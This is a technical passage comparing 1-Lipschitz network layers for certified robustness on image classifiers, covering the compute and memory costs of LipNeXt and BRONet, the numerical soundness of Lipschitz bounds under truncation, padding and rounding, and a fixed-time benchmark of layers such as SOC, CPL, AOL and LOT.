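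LipNeXt's activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. MaxMin is closely related, since it is equivalent to rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one and rotating back, which gives the larger and the smaller of the original two.

### Two matrix products per position

The matrices $Q$ and $R^\top$ are adjacent, so the network can multiply them once and reuse the product at every position. Each position then needs two products of a $c\times c$ matrix with a vector. The activation prevents further merging with the next block. A block therefore takes $2s^2c^2$ MACs per image, both in training and at inference, which is 2/9 (22%) of a 3 × 3 convolution with the same number of channels. BRO and Cayley also come to 22% by MAC count, excluding their Fourier transforms.

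In training, the optimiser adds up to $10c^3$ MACs per block for the two matrices. No backward pass runs through this work, so the fair comparison is with the whole training step, which takes about three times the forward pass:

$$\frac{10c^3}{3\cdot2bs^2c^2}=\frac{1.7\,c}{b\,s^2}.$$

This is 0.3% in the early layer and 21% in the late layer. LipNeXt has no layer like the late one, because it keeps LiResNet's 16 × 16 positions throughout. With 4,096 channels and a batch of 1,024, the optimiser adds 2.6% if eight GPUs split its computation, and 21% if each GPU repeats all of it.

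Memory is a larger burden. The optimiser keeps five numbers per weight: its current value, its older value, the sum of updates and Adam's two averages. For two billion parameters, that is about 43 GB at 32-bit precision, not counting gradients and activations.

### Number formats

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with nearly the same range as 32-bit floating point (float32) but a rounding error of up to 0.4%. Compared with float32, bfloat16 halves the memory for activations and lets GPUs multiply matrices much faster. The other two ImageNet designs could not use it. *LipNeXt* reports that LiResNet occasionally overflowed in bfloat16 and had to run in float32. Since the two formats have almost the same range, the overflow probably starts with inaccurate norm estimates. BRONet needs complex numbers, which common software stores as two 32-bit parts, so each complex number takes four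 times the memory of a bfloat16 value.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched three small dense networks for certified inputs with a differently classified neighbour inside the certified radius. The search found such pairs in float32 only at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and in float16, which has a rounding error of 0.05%, at radii from 0.0004 to 0.009. It found no false certificates in float32 for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

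Rounding in bfloat16 is eight times as coarse as in float16. If the radii grew in proportion, they would reach 0.07, half the usual test radius of 0.141. This is a rough extrapolation to a very different kind of network, but a good reason to certify in float32 even after training in bfloat16. Float32 is slower, but certification takes only one forward pass, so it adds little computation.

### Speed and accuracy on ImageNet

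The table gives the training times reported in *LipNeXt* for one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The largest model was trained on two such machines, and *LipNeXt* reports the equivalent time for one machine. Certified accuracy is measured at radius 36/255. *LipNeXt* lists LiResNet with 51 million parameters, although the original LiResNet paper gives 86 million.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
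|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83M | yes | not reported | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | not reported | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 20 times as many parameters as LiResNet but takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch. A count of the operations gives about 275 billion MACs per image for LipNeXt's forward pass and about 10 billion for LiResNet's, so the GPUs must have performed operations about 17 times faster when training LipNeXt.

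Much of the difference must come from bfloat16 and from large matrix products, which suit GPUs better than convolutions with a few hundred channels. A constraint that needs less computation cannot explain it, because LiResNet's power iteration was already a small part of its arithmetic. An H100's peak rate in bfloat16 is twice its rate for 32-bit numbers if the software lets the GPU round them to fewer bits before multiplying, and 15 times if it does not. LipNeXt reached about half of the bfloat16 peak.

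The low overhead of LipNeXt's constraint matters more in comparison with other orthogonal layers. At 4,096 channels and 16 × 16 positions, a BRO layer with $n=c/8$ would take $32c^3$ MACs to build its matrices, and training would have to differentiate through them. By the published formula, those matrices would hold 8.6 billion values per layer, compared with 34 million weights in a LipNeXt block. A BRO network of this width would not fit on the GPUs, so the new optimiser and the shifts made the larger size possible.

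The contribution of model size is easier to see on smaller datasets, where *LipNeXt* includes a model about as large as its competitors. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 without generated images.

| | LiResNet with Cholesky layers, 83M | BRONet, 68–75M | LipNeXt, 64M | LipNeXt, 256M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.8% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 40.2% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
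| Tiny-ImageNet | 26.2% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

At similar size, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and quadrupling its parameters adds another 2.0 to 3.0. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt takes about 17 billion MACs per image, while a LiResNet of similar size takes about 7 billion, because many of LiResNet's parameters are in dense layers that are applied only once per image. LipNeXt's lead at similar size reflects the combined effect of its optimiser, shifts, position term and activation. On CIFAR-10, the position term alone added 1.1 points and the activation 0.5. No experiment keeps this architecture and replaces only the optimiser, for example with Cholesky orthogonalisation, so nobody knows whether moving along the manifold improves accuracy or only reduces the computation needed for training.

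Little of the improvement from LiResNet to BRONet came from the constraint either. Lai and colleagues started from a LiResNet that scored 35.3% on ImageNet and changed one part at a time. A new loss function added 1.3 points, a different pooling layer added 0.5, and the BRO layers added another 0.5.

Generated images had a larger effect than any of these changes. Two million of them raised BRONet from 37.6% to 40.7%, within half a point of a LipNeXt with about 25 times as many parameters. Increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters doubled the time per epoch and added 0.9 points. LipNeXt might also gain from generated images, since they raised its 256-million-parameter model from 73.2% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10.

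At radius 1, LipNeXt's advantage over LiResNet is greater, at 22.4% against 14.2%. On 400 ImageNet classes at this radius, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels at a depth of 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, in nearly equal steps. Adding depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks. Some of LipNeXt's lead may come from tuning, however. It was trained for radii up to 1.5 times the test radius, while LiResNet's standard schedule goes up to twice the test radius, which is a much harder target when the test radius is 1.

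## The cost of making the bound exact

Training code often stops a calculation before it converges. BCOP typically runs three Björck–Bowie steps, SOC sums six terms of its series, and CPL runs one round of power iteration. A certificate holds only if the final weights meet the bound, so someone has to remove or measure the remaining error before deployment. For most layers, this takes about as much arithmetic as a few training steps.

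### Errors in the safe direction

An error that pushes a layer's norm above 1 can make certified radii too large, while one that leaves it below 1 only makes them smaller than necessary.

Cayley and BRO use closed formulas, so their matrices are orthogonal up to rounding error. Cholesky orthogonalisation is nearly as exact. In Orthogonium, Boissin and colleagues add a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal of $VV^\top$ to keep the factorisation from failing. The resulting matrix $W$ satisfies $WW^\top=I-\varepsilon L^{-1}L^{-\top}$, where $L$ is the Cholesky factor of $VV^\top+\varepsilon I$, so its singular values are slightly below 1. The small constant in SLL's first implementation had the opposite effect.

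AOL and the Fantastic Four bound are also safe, because they never underestimate a norm. SOC computes the Fantastic Four bound from four reshaped copies of the kernel, but the bound is too loose to use directly in a certificate. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) applied it to an ordinary ResNet-18 and multiplied the results over all layers. The product was 88 times the one from power iteration, or about 25% too high per convolution.

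A computed upper bound is safe only if numerical error can't push it below the true norm. Fantastic Four uses four matrix norms, which the standard code estimates by power iteration, a method that approaches each norm from below. For one layer of the ResNet-18, the computed bound was 2.03, below the true norm of 2.05.

Björck–Bowie steps are safe to stop early, at least in exact arithmetic, because the updated singular value, $(3\sigma-\sigma^3)/2$, never exceeds 1 for any $\sigma$ between 0 and 2. A value of 1.1 drops to 0.98 in one step, so the iteration also corrects a moderate underestimate of the norm used for the initial scaling. LOT's Newton steps follow the same rule.

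BCOP builds its kernel from such matrices, and the kernel still satisfies the Lipschitz bound. If $R$ has singular values slightly below 1, the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $N=RR^\top$ lie between 0 and 1. The kernel $[N, I-N]$ then multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\lambda+(1-\lambda)e^{i\omega}$. This is a weighted average of two numbers of magnitude 1, so its magnitude is at most 1.

### An underestimate of 2.5%, followed through 20 layers

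Power iteration errs in the unsafe direction because it underestimates the largest singular value. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1.8, and a starting vector halfway between the two singular directions, the estimates after one, two and three rounds are 1.913, 1.933 and 1.950. If the layer divides its weights by the third estimate, its norm is $2/1.950=1.0255$ instead of 1.

In a network of 20 such layers, the product of the norms is $1.0255^{20}=1.65$. In the earlier example, the gap of 0.5 between "cat" and "dog" gave a certified radius of 0.354. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.65, the same gap guarantees a radius of only 0.214, so a perturbation of length 0.3 could change a prediction certified as safe. This is the worst case, in which the most stretched directions of all 20 layers line up. Ten rounds would give an estimate of 1.9966 and a guaranteed radius of 0.342.

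Larger matrices need more rounds because their top singular values are closer together. Delattre and colleagues tested 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. After ten rounds the estimate was 3.3% too low on average, which over 20 layers would allow a stretch of 1.94. After 100 rounds it was 0.14% too low, which would allow a stretch of up to 1.03. The warm start reduces this error during training, but not in a fresh run from a random vector.

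### SOC, LOT and ECO

SOC's series can err in either direction. The eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary numbers $i\theta$, where $\theta$ is an angle of rotation. If the series stops after $A^5/5!$, as it does with six terms, the layer multiplies the corresponding part of the input by a number whose squared magnitude is

$$1+\frac{\theta^6}{360}-\frac{\theta^8}{960}+\frac{\theta^{10}}{14400}.$$

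For angles up to SOC's limit of 2.1, the magnitude peaks at 1.0047, at $\theta=1.59$. Twenty layers could stretch a distance by 10%. With the 12 terms that *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* uses for evaluation, one layer could stretch it by at most 0.0015%, and 20 layers by at most 0.03%.

Stopping one term earlier, after $A^4/4!$, keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 in this range but shrinks some inputs by 15% at $\theta=1.8$. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) gives five training terms for SOC, which therefore keep the constant within 1 only if the input counts as one of the five.

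Lai and colleagues cite Béthune and colleagues' *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) for the observation that SOC's truncated series can produce layers that are not 1-Lipschitz. The calculation above supports this for six terms. With 12 terms, a noticeable violation would require an exponent with a norm well above 2.1 or some other fault in the code.

Lai and colleagues also found that LOT's Newton iteration loses orthogonality, even in 64-bit arithmetic, when the free matrix is ill-conditioned (its smallest singular values are tiny compared with its largest). Replacing LOT's identity initialisation with Kaiming initialisation, a standard choice of random weights, was enough to produce a non-orthogonal layer.

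The number of steps explains part of this. One step multiplies a small singular value by at most 1.5, so ten steps multiply it by at most 58. In a random 128 × 128 matrix, the smallest singular value is typically a few hundred times smaller than the largest. A singular value of 1/256 grows to only 0.22 after ten steps. The resulting layer is far from orthogonal, but its certificates remain valid. Lai and colleagues blame numerical instability, and rounding errors could make a singular value too large or too small.

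The clearest failure was in the released code for ECO (Explicitly Constructed Orthogonal convolutions), which constructs its matrices in the frequency domain and transforms them back into a kernel. According to the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"*, Prach and colleagues planned to include ECO in their benchmark but left it out after two separate checks showed that its layers were not 1-Lipschitz, at least in the benchmark's architecture.

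### More steps, but only once

The usual remedy is to run few iterations in training and many before deployment. The *Technical Appendix* states that 3 Björck–Bowie steps are often enough for training and about 15 for inference, while Boissin and colleagues recommend 12 to 25. A singular value of 0.1 rises to only 0.33 after 3 steps but reaches 0.998 after 8. Fifteen steps are enough even for a value of 0.01.

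Building a 3 × 3 BCOP kernel with 15 steps takes $72c^3$ MACs by the formula $c^3kt+c^3k^3$, twice as many as with 3 steps. In the late layer, $72c^3$ MACs is equal to one convolution of a 256-image batch. Using 15 steps instead of 3 throughout training would therefore add the equivalent of half a convolution to every forward pass through this layer, but using 15 steps only once, at the end of training, adds almost no computation.

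SOC is the exception, because its extra terms add work for every image unless the layer uses Orthogonium's merged kernel.

Extra steps also change the weights, so the network with 15 steps differs slightly from the one that training optimised. Accuracy and certified radii have to be measured on the 15-step network.

### Checking the finished layers

The cheapest check needs one forward pass. For a batch of $b$ images, let $a_i$ be the output of some layer for image $i$ and $\mu$ the average of these outputs. The batch activation variance is

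$$\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^b\|a_i-\mu\|_2^2 .$$

The variance cannot increase through a 1-Lipschitz layer $f$. The mean squared distance from the outputs $f(a_i)$ to their own average is at most their mean squared distance to $f(\mu)$, and each $f(a_i)$ is no farther from $f(\mu)$ than $a_i$ was from $\mu$. The variance rose in the ECO network, so at least one of its layers was not 1-Lipschitz. A falling variance doesn't prove that a layer is 1-Lipschitz, because the layer can triple distances in one direction and still reduce the variance if it shrinks distances enough in the others.

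Power iteration estimates the norm of each linear layer directly. On a full convolution, 100 rounds take $0.78C$ at a batch size of 256. An estimate clearly above 1 proves a violation, and this was the second check that ECO failed. But an estimate of 1.000 doesn't prove that the norm is at most 1, because the estimate may still be rising.

One can compute all singular values of a convolution with circular padding by taking the Fourier transform of its kernel and then a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the matrix at every frequency. This method is exact up to rounding, but slow.

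Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced for this purpose, gives an upper bound at every step. It starts from $G_1=W$ and repeatedly forms

$$G_{t+1}=G_t^*G_t ,$$

which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm of $G_t$ is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so

$$\|G_t\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{2^t}\Big)^{1/2^t}\;\ge\;\sigma_1 .$$

As the powers grow, the largest singular value dominates the sum. For the matrix with singular values 2 and 1.8, the successive bounds are 2.691, 2.269, 2.092, 2.021, 2.002 and 2.00004. Implementations rescale the matrix before each product and undo the scaling at the end, because the numbers would otherwise soon overflow.

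A Gram step takes a full matrix product, while a round of power iteration takes only two matrix-vector products. But few Gram steps are enough, and GPUs compute matrix products efficiently. The table shows the measurements on the random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices.

| Method | Error in the norm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | 3.3% too low | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | 0.14% too low | 10.3 ms |
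| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | 0.0002% too low | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 steps | 0.0007% too high | 1.8 ms |
| SVD | reference | 1,470 ms |

For a convolution with circular padding, Gram iteration runs on the matrices of all frequencies in parallel. Six products take $6s^2c^3$ MACs, which is $0.33C$ in the early layer and $1.33C$ in the late one. The next table lists each method's computed norm and running time on two 3 × 3 convolutions of the ResNet-18.

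| | Norm, 128 channels | Time | Norm, 512 channels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | 5.72 | 0.78 s | 9.04 | 0.79 s |
| Fourier transform and SVD | 5.72 | 4.85 s | 9.09 | 2.80 s |
| Fantastic Four | 7.21 | 0.026 s | 10.45 | 0.026 s |
| Gram iteration | 5.72 | 0.0011 s | 9.09 | 0.0014 s |

Gram iteration lengthens training but is fast enough to use at every step. Delattre and colleagues used it this way to penalise norms above 1 in a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 31.9 seconds, up from 11.4 without the penalty. With power iteration on the full convolutions it took 95 seconds, and with the SVD 6,750. On ImageNet, where the convolutions take far longer, the time per epoch rose only from 746 to 782 seconds.

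### Padding can undo the guarantee

The ResNet-18 uses zero padding, but the Fourier version of Gram iteration assumes circular padding. For another of the network's 128-channel layers, Gram iteration gave 4.39 and power iteration on the zero-padded convolution gave 4.41. Power iteration never overestimates the spectral norm, so 4.39 is not an upper bound for that layer, although Delattre and colleagues describe their values as always above the reference.

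For example, on a ring of three positions, the kernel $(0.5, -0.5)$ has a norm of 0.866. It responds most strongly to values that alternate in sign, which do not fit on a ring of odd length. With zero padding instead of wrap-around, the norm is 0.901.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) offers two solutions. One multiplies the circular bound by a correction factor that is larger for smaller images. The other repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself, which directly gives a valid bound for zero padding.

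The first of these self-convolutions is the one AOL uses, so further steps give a tighter version of AOL's rescaling. With three steps instead of one, the certified accuracy of SLL networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from 62.8% to 63.5% for a small network and from 63.7% to 64.6% for a larger one. But each step enlarges the kernel, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, then 9 × 9, then 17 × 17. The three steps take $c^3(3^4+5^4+9^4)=7{,}267c^3$ MACs, about 90 times as many as AOL's single step. In the late layer, that is about $100C$, which is reasonable for a final check but a lot to repeat at every training step.

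A layer whose norm slightly exceeds 1 does not need retraining, because the certified radius can be divided by the network's Lipschitz constant. If Gram iteration bounds the norm of each of 20 layers at 1.001, the constant is at most 1.0202, and the radius falls from 0.354 to 0.347. Tests need tight tolerances because these errors compound across layers. Orthogonium's tests allow singular values to differ from 1 by up to 0.0001 for some methods and 0.005 for others. Over 20 layers, the network could then stretch distances by up to 0.2% and 10.5%, respectively.

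### Rounding error

All of these bounds assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can enter in the calculation of the certificate and in the network's own forward pass.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), by Tobler and colleagues, describes an extreme certification error. For a small model with tiny weights, the original GloRo code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would certify every prediction at any radius. The correct bound was about $7\times10^{-12}$. Tobler and colleagues avoid such errors by computing with exact fractions, but this took tens of hours for the first layer of a dense CIFAR-10 network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes interval arithmetic instead, in which every operation returns a lower and an upper limit, and the certificate uses the lower limit of the radius.

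Murray reduced the runtime from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds on a laptop. The method runs 12 steps of Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, bounds the rounding error of each product, and adds that bound to the result. The norms agreed with the exact-fraction results to about ten digits.

Errors in the forward pass need a different treatment, because a larger Lipschitz constant cannot cover them. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart. Murray therefore subtracts a separate allowance and certifies a radius $\epsilon$ only if, for every rival class $j$,

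$$m_j-L_j\,\epsilon-(E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}})>0 .$$

Here $m_j$ is the computed gap to class $j$ and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of that gap. The two $E$ terms bound the rounding error in the gap at the original input and at any input within the radius. The method computes these terms layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most roughly the layer's norm, then adds new error proportional to the size of its activations.

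Making the bound exact lowers certified accuracy somewhat. The table shows certified robust accuracy for three dense networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses a 64-bit run of the same network to measure the actual sizes of the activations and errors.

| Dataset and radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
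| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, and on CIFAR-10 the length of an input plus the radius is 207 times the radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost only 0.8 points on a handwriting task where this ratio was 35. The check takes 6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, or 14 with the measurements, but it certified nothing at 16-bit precision.

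For ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the allowance is probably far larger than the real error, since Murray's search found no false certificates for test images at these radii. It did find some after Murray deliberately added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy stayed at 98.3%, but subtracting such large numbers leaves large rounding errors. The exact-fraction certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them the search found a differently classified image within the certified radius. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of change, it found such images for 370 test images, or 7.9% of those certified. Murray's check certified no images for these altered networks.

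The proofs cover dense networks whose activation acts on each value separately. They don't cover MaxMin, although it only reorders values and adds no rounding error. Murray expects the theory to extend to zero-padded convolutions and, with one more error term, to residual connections. Cayley, LOT and BRO would also need error bounds for their Fourier transforms.

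## Certified accuracy for a given training time

A layer that takes longer to train can still be the better choice if it certifies more images after the same total training time. Published results are hard to compare on this basis because research groups use different networks and training schedules. The CIFAR-10 results in the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* come from networks with 2 million to 236 million parameters, and larger networks and longer training usually raise the score whatever the layer. Prach and colleagues therefore fixed the network, loss function and training time, and varied only the layers.

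### Equal hours instead of equal epochs

The benchmark covers AOL, BCOP, CPL, Cayley, LOT, SLL and SOC. It puts each layer into the same plain network, which has 26 convolutions for CIFAR images and extra blocks for larger ones. The network comes in four sizes, XS, S, M and L, with about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters, or fewer with BCOP. Size M contains the early and late layers of the worked examples. The four datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same image size but 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at 256 × 256 pixels.

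For each layer and size, Prach and colleagues timed 100 training batches, calculated how many epochs would fit into 2, 10 or 24 hours on one GPU, and trained for that many. Each time budget had its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule, so the two-hour results are not intermediate checkpoints from 24-hour runs.

Training all layers for the same number of epochs would give the slower ones more GPU hours. On CIFAR-10 at size M, for example, AOL completed 367 epochs in two hours, while Cayley needed ten hours for 350. At those points, Cayley had a certified accuracy of 60.2% and AOL 57.0%. After two hours each, however, AOL led by 57.0% to 55.8%, and after 24 hours both were at 61.0%.

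A fixed time also turns model size into a real choice. A larger network can represent more, but it completes fewer epochs.

### Measured seconds against operation counts

The table compares the layers at size M on CIFAR data. The operation counts are averages over the four blocks of 3 × 3 convolutions, with three Björck–Bowie steps for BCOP and ten Newton steps for LOT. The times in seconds are calculated from the number of epochs completed in two hours. The memory figures are calculated from the published formulas for the same twenty convolutions, at 4 bytes per value.

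| Layer | MACs, forward pass | Seconds per epoch | Epochs in 24 hours | Training memory by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | $2.01C$ | 14 | 6,264 | 2.0 GB |
| AOL | $1.32C$ | 20 | 4,404 | 0.9 GB |
| SLL | $2.32C$ | 20 | 4,236 | 2.2 GB |
| SOC | $5.00C$ | 36 | 2,412 | 3.2 GB |
| BCOP | $1.14C$ | 77 | 1,128 | 0.9 GB |
| Cayley | $0.22C$ | 103 | 840 | 2.1 GB |
| LOT | $4.28C$ | 655 | 132 | 15.3 GB |

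The counts predict training time well for layers that spend nearly all their time on ordinary convolutions. By the counts, SOC should take 2.5 times as long as CPL, and it took 2.3 to 2.6 times as long at all four sizes. SOC and CPL take about 7 seconds per $C$ in their counts, and SLL takes 9.

AOL needs 15 seconds per $C$, BCOP 67, LOT 153 and Cayley 479. Cayley has the lowest count but is the second slowest. BCOP has the second-lowest count but takes more than twice as long as SOC, because its code runs many small operations one after another.

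Another reason LOT's count is too low is that the averages leave out the network's last block, which consists of five 1 × 1 convolutions with 1,024 channels. According to the formula, LOT does slightly more work in these five layers than in the twenty 3 × 3 convolutions combined.

Cayley's operation count still doesn't match its speed at inference, when the matrices are cached. Cached Cayley and CPL networks were equally fast, although Cayley performs only one-eighteenth as many operations on the inputs. Prach and colleagues point to Winograd's algorithm, which PyTorch uses for small kernels and which can make a convolution up to 2.5 times faster. This explains only a small part of the factor of 18, so the Fourier transforms and complex numbers must account for most of it.

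### Memory as a hard limit

LOT at size L could not be trained because it did not fit into 80 GB of GPU memory. Reducing the batch size doesn't help much, because the matrices that fill the memory come from the weights. Prach and colleagues made it fit by using two Newton steps instead of ten, but the accuracy was so far below that of the other layers that they left the results out.

Doubling the width doubles the memory for activations but quadruples the terms that grow with $c^2$. The $c^2$ terms dominated the measurements for BCOP, Cayley and LOT, so these layers are harder to widen than the other four. This is surprising for BCOP, because three Björck–Bowie steps should need slightly less memory for the weights than AOL's rescaling ($36c^2$ values against $45c^2$). With the 20 steps that Li and colleagues originally used, the formula gives $87c^2$, so the number of steps in the benchmark's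 code may explain the difference.

On Imagenette, Prach and colleagues used a 48 GB GPU and reduced the batch size from 256 to 64 images to save memory. They report Imagenette results for LOT only at size S and for Cayley only at sizes S and M.

### Certified accuracy after 24 hours

The next table gives each layer's best certified accuracy (in percent) at radius 36/255 after 24 hours of training, and the size of the network that reached it. The 2024 benchmark had no Imagenette result for LOT, so that number comes from *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025), a doctoral thesis that repeats the benchmark.

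| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 (M) | 34.9 (M) | 21.2 (M) | 78.4 (M) |
| CPL | 65.2 (L) | 33.2 (M) | 20.3 (M) | 82.4 (M) |
| LOT | 64.6 (S) | 32.5 (S) | 21.9 (S) | 79.6 (S) |
| SLL | 62.8 (M) | 30.5 (S) | 18.8 (L) | 78.0 (M) |
| AOL | 61.5 (L) | 31.4 (M) | 21.0 (M) | 79.9 (M) |
| BCOP | 61.5 (L) | 31.2 (M) | 17.2 (M) | 80.1 (M) |
| Cayley | 61.1 (S) | 30.5 (S and M) | 19.5 (S) | 75.8 (S) |

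SOC, CPL and LOT lead on both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, LOT moves into first place, AOL rises to third and BCOP drops to last. On Imagenette, CPL leads by more than two points, BCOP comes second and SOC falls to fifth.

Prach and colleagues attribute the ranking on Imagenette to image size. The work AOL and BCOP do to compute a kernel doesn't depend on image size, so on large images it is small compared with the convolution itself. SOC, by contrast, has to apply several convolutions to every large image.

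The epoch counts do not support this explanation for SOC. At size M, SOC completed 68 Imagenette epochs in two hours and BCOP completed 51, but BCOP scored 1.7 points higher after 24 hours. LOT does not fit the explanation either. Its computation on the weights grows with image size, but at size S it scored 79.6%, second only to CPL's 80.8%. The other five layers scored between 74.7% and 76.8%.

Speed differences also matter less on this dataset, because loading the images took a large share of the time and Prach and colleagues counted that time in the budget. At size S, AOL, CPL and SLL completed 136, 136 and 134 epochs, which suggests that data loading mostly limited the speed of all three.

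Imagenette is an easy test of robustness at this radius. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change 1,296 colour values by one step each, out of 3,072 in a CIFAR image and 196,608 in an Imagenette image. Certified accuracy on Imagenette is therefore close to ordinary accuracy (82.4% certified and 86.5% ordinary for the best CPL network), and the Imagenette column largely reflects how well networks with each layer classify unperturbed photographs.

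The budget matters too. The following table shows the best CIFAR-10 result of each layer at any size, again in percent.

| Layer | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 60.3 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| CPL | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| LOT | 59.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| SLL | 59.8 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| AOL | 57.9 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| BCOP | 57.9 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Cayley | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.1 |

CPL had the highest certified accuracy after two hours of training, and SOC had the highest after ten. Two hours with CPL also gave slightly higher certified accuracy than 24 hours with AOL, BCOP or Cayley.

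Short training times produce much larger differences between the layers on Imagenette. After two hours, certified accuracy was 73.5% for the best CPL network, 50.4% for the best SOC network and 15.6% for the best BCOP network. BCOP's rise to second place happened almost entirely in the later hours.

### Why a slow layer can win

LOT and SOC are among the best layers when training time is fixed, although they are slow. At size XS on CIFAR-10, LOT reached 59.6% after 222 epochs, while AOL reached 55.6% after 837.

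Extra epochs bring diminishing returns. According to Prach, the training loss of a 1-Lipschitz network often falls only with the logarithm of the number of epochs, so each doubling of the training time reduces it by about the same amount. CPL at size M gained 3.1 points when the training time rose from 2 to 10 hours, but only 0.4 points from 10 to 24. SOC takes 2.6 times as long per epoch as CPL, so for a given training time it is little more than one doubling of epochs behind, and a modest advantage per epoch is enough to make up the difference.

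The benchmark's results for skip connections and identity initialisation suggest that the advantage per epoch comes from how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. The *Technical Appendix* proposes that when MaxMin alternates with layers far from the identity, the activations of different images probably become more alike with depth. The images' class scores then differ less, and the gaps between scores shrink, which reduces the certified radii.

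CPL, SLL and SOC have a further safeguard, because each divides by a bound on a norm. If an update makes that bound loose, the layer moves towards the identity, which does little harm. These layers should therefore tolerate high learning rates. The tuned rates on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, at 0.02 to 0.09 for these three layers and 0.001 to 0.007 for BCOP. But AOL and LOT also did best with rates of 0.01 to 0.08, so the safeguard can't be the only thing that permits high learning rates.

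Prach and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1 × 1 kernels, which complete more epochs in the same time but have far fewer parameters. Almost all of them did worse than their 3 × 3 counterparts. For AOL at size M, certified accuracy after 24 hours was 56.7% with 1 × 1 kernels, compared with 61.0% with 3 × 3 kernels.

### Why size M often beats size L

Size M scored higher than size L in 19 of the 23 cases with 24-hour results for both. In one of those 19, the size L run failed: BCOP stayed at chance level on Imagenette. Prach and colleagues attribute the pattern to L completing fewer epochs.

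Most of the CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. When training time increased from 10 to 24 hours, the six layers that fit at size L gained an average of 2.5 points at that size and only 0.6 at size M, so the larger networks were further from fully trained. The extra parameters help when there are enough epochs. AOL reached 61.5% at size L after 996 epochs, compared with 60.7% at size M after 1,835.

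SOC, which has the top CIFAR-10 score, is an exception. Its M network reached 66.0% after 1,005 epochs, and its L network reached 65.4% after 924. These epoch counts are too close to explain why the L network did no better with four times as many parameters.

Tuning is a more likely cause. After two hours, SOC reached 53.2% at size S and 60.3% at size M, although the smaller network had completed 336 epochs and the larger one only 201. No other layer gained more than half a point from S to M in that time. The tuned learning rate for SOC was 0.07 at size M but only 0.02 at sizes S and L, so the search may have missed a good setting for those two. If so, SOC's best possible result at size L is higher than its benchmark result.

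### How far to trust the ranking

Prach and colleagues chose the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by random search. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they ran 16 trials of two hours each, or 12 on Imagenette, and kept the setting with the best certified accuracy on held-out training images. They also used this setting for the 10-hour and 24-hour runs.

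With sixteen trials over two parameters, the settings found depend a lot on chance, as SOC's results suggest. The method also disadvantages slow layers the most. LOT at size M completed only 11 epochs in the two hours allowed for each trial, and the best learning rate for 11 epochs need not be the best for the 132 epochs of a 24-hour run. The training budgets also exclude the search, which took 32 GPU hours per combination, so repeating a result from the longest run, 24 hours, takes 56 GPU hours if the layer has not been tuned.

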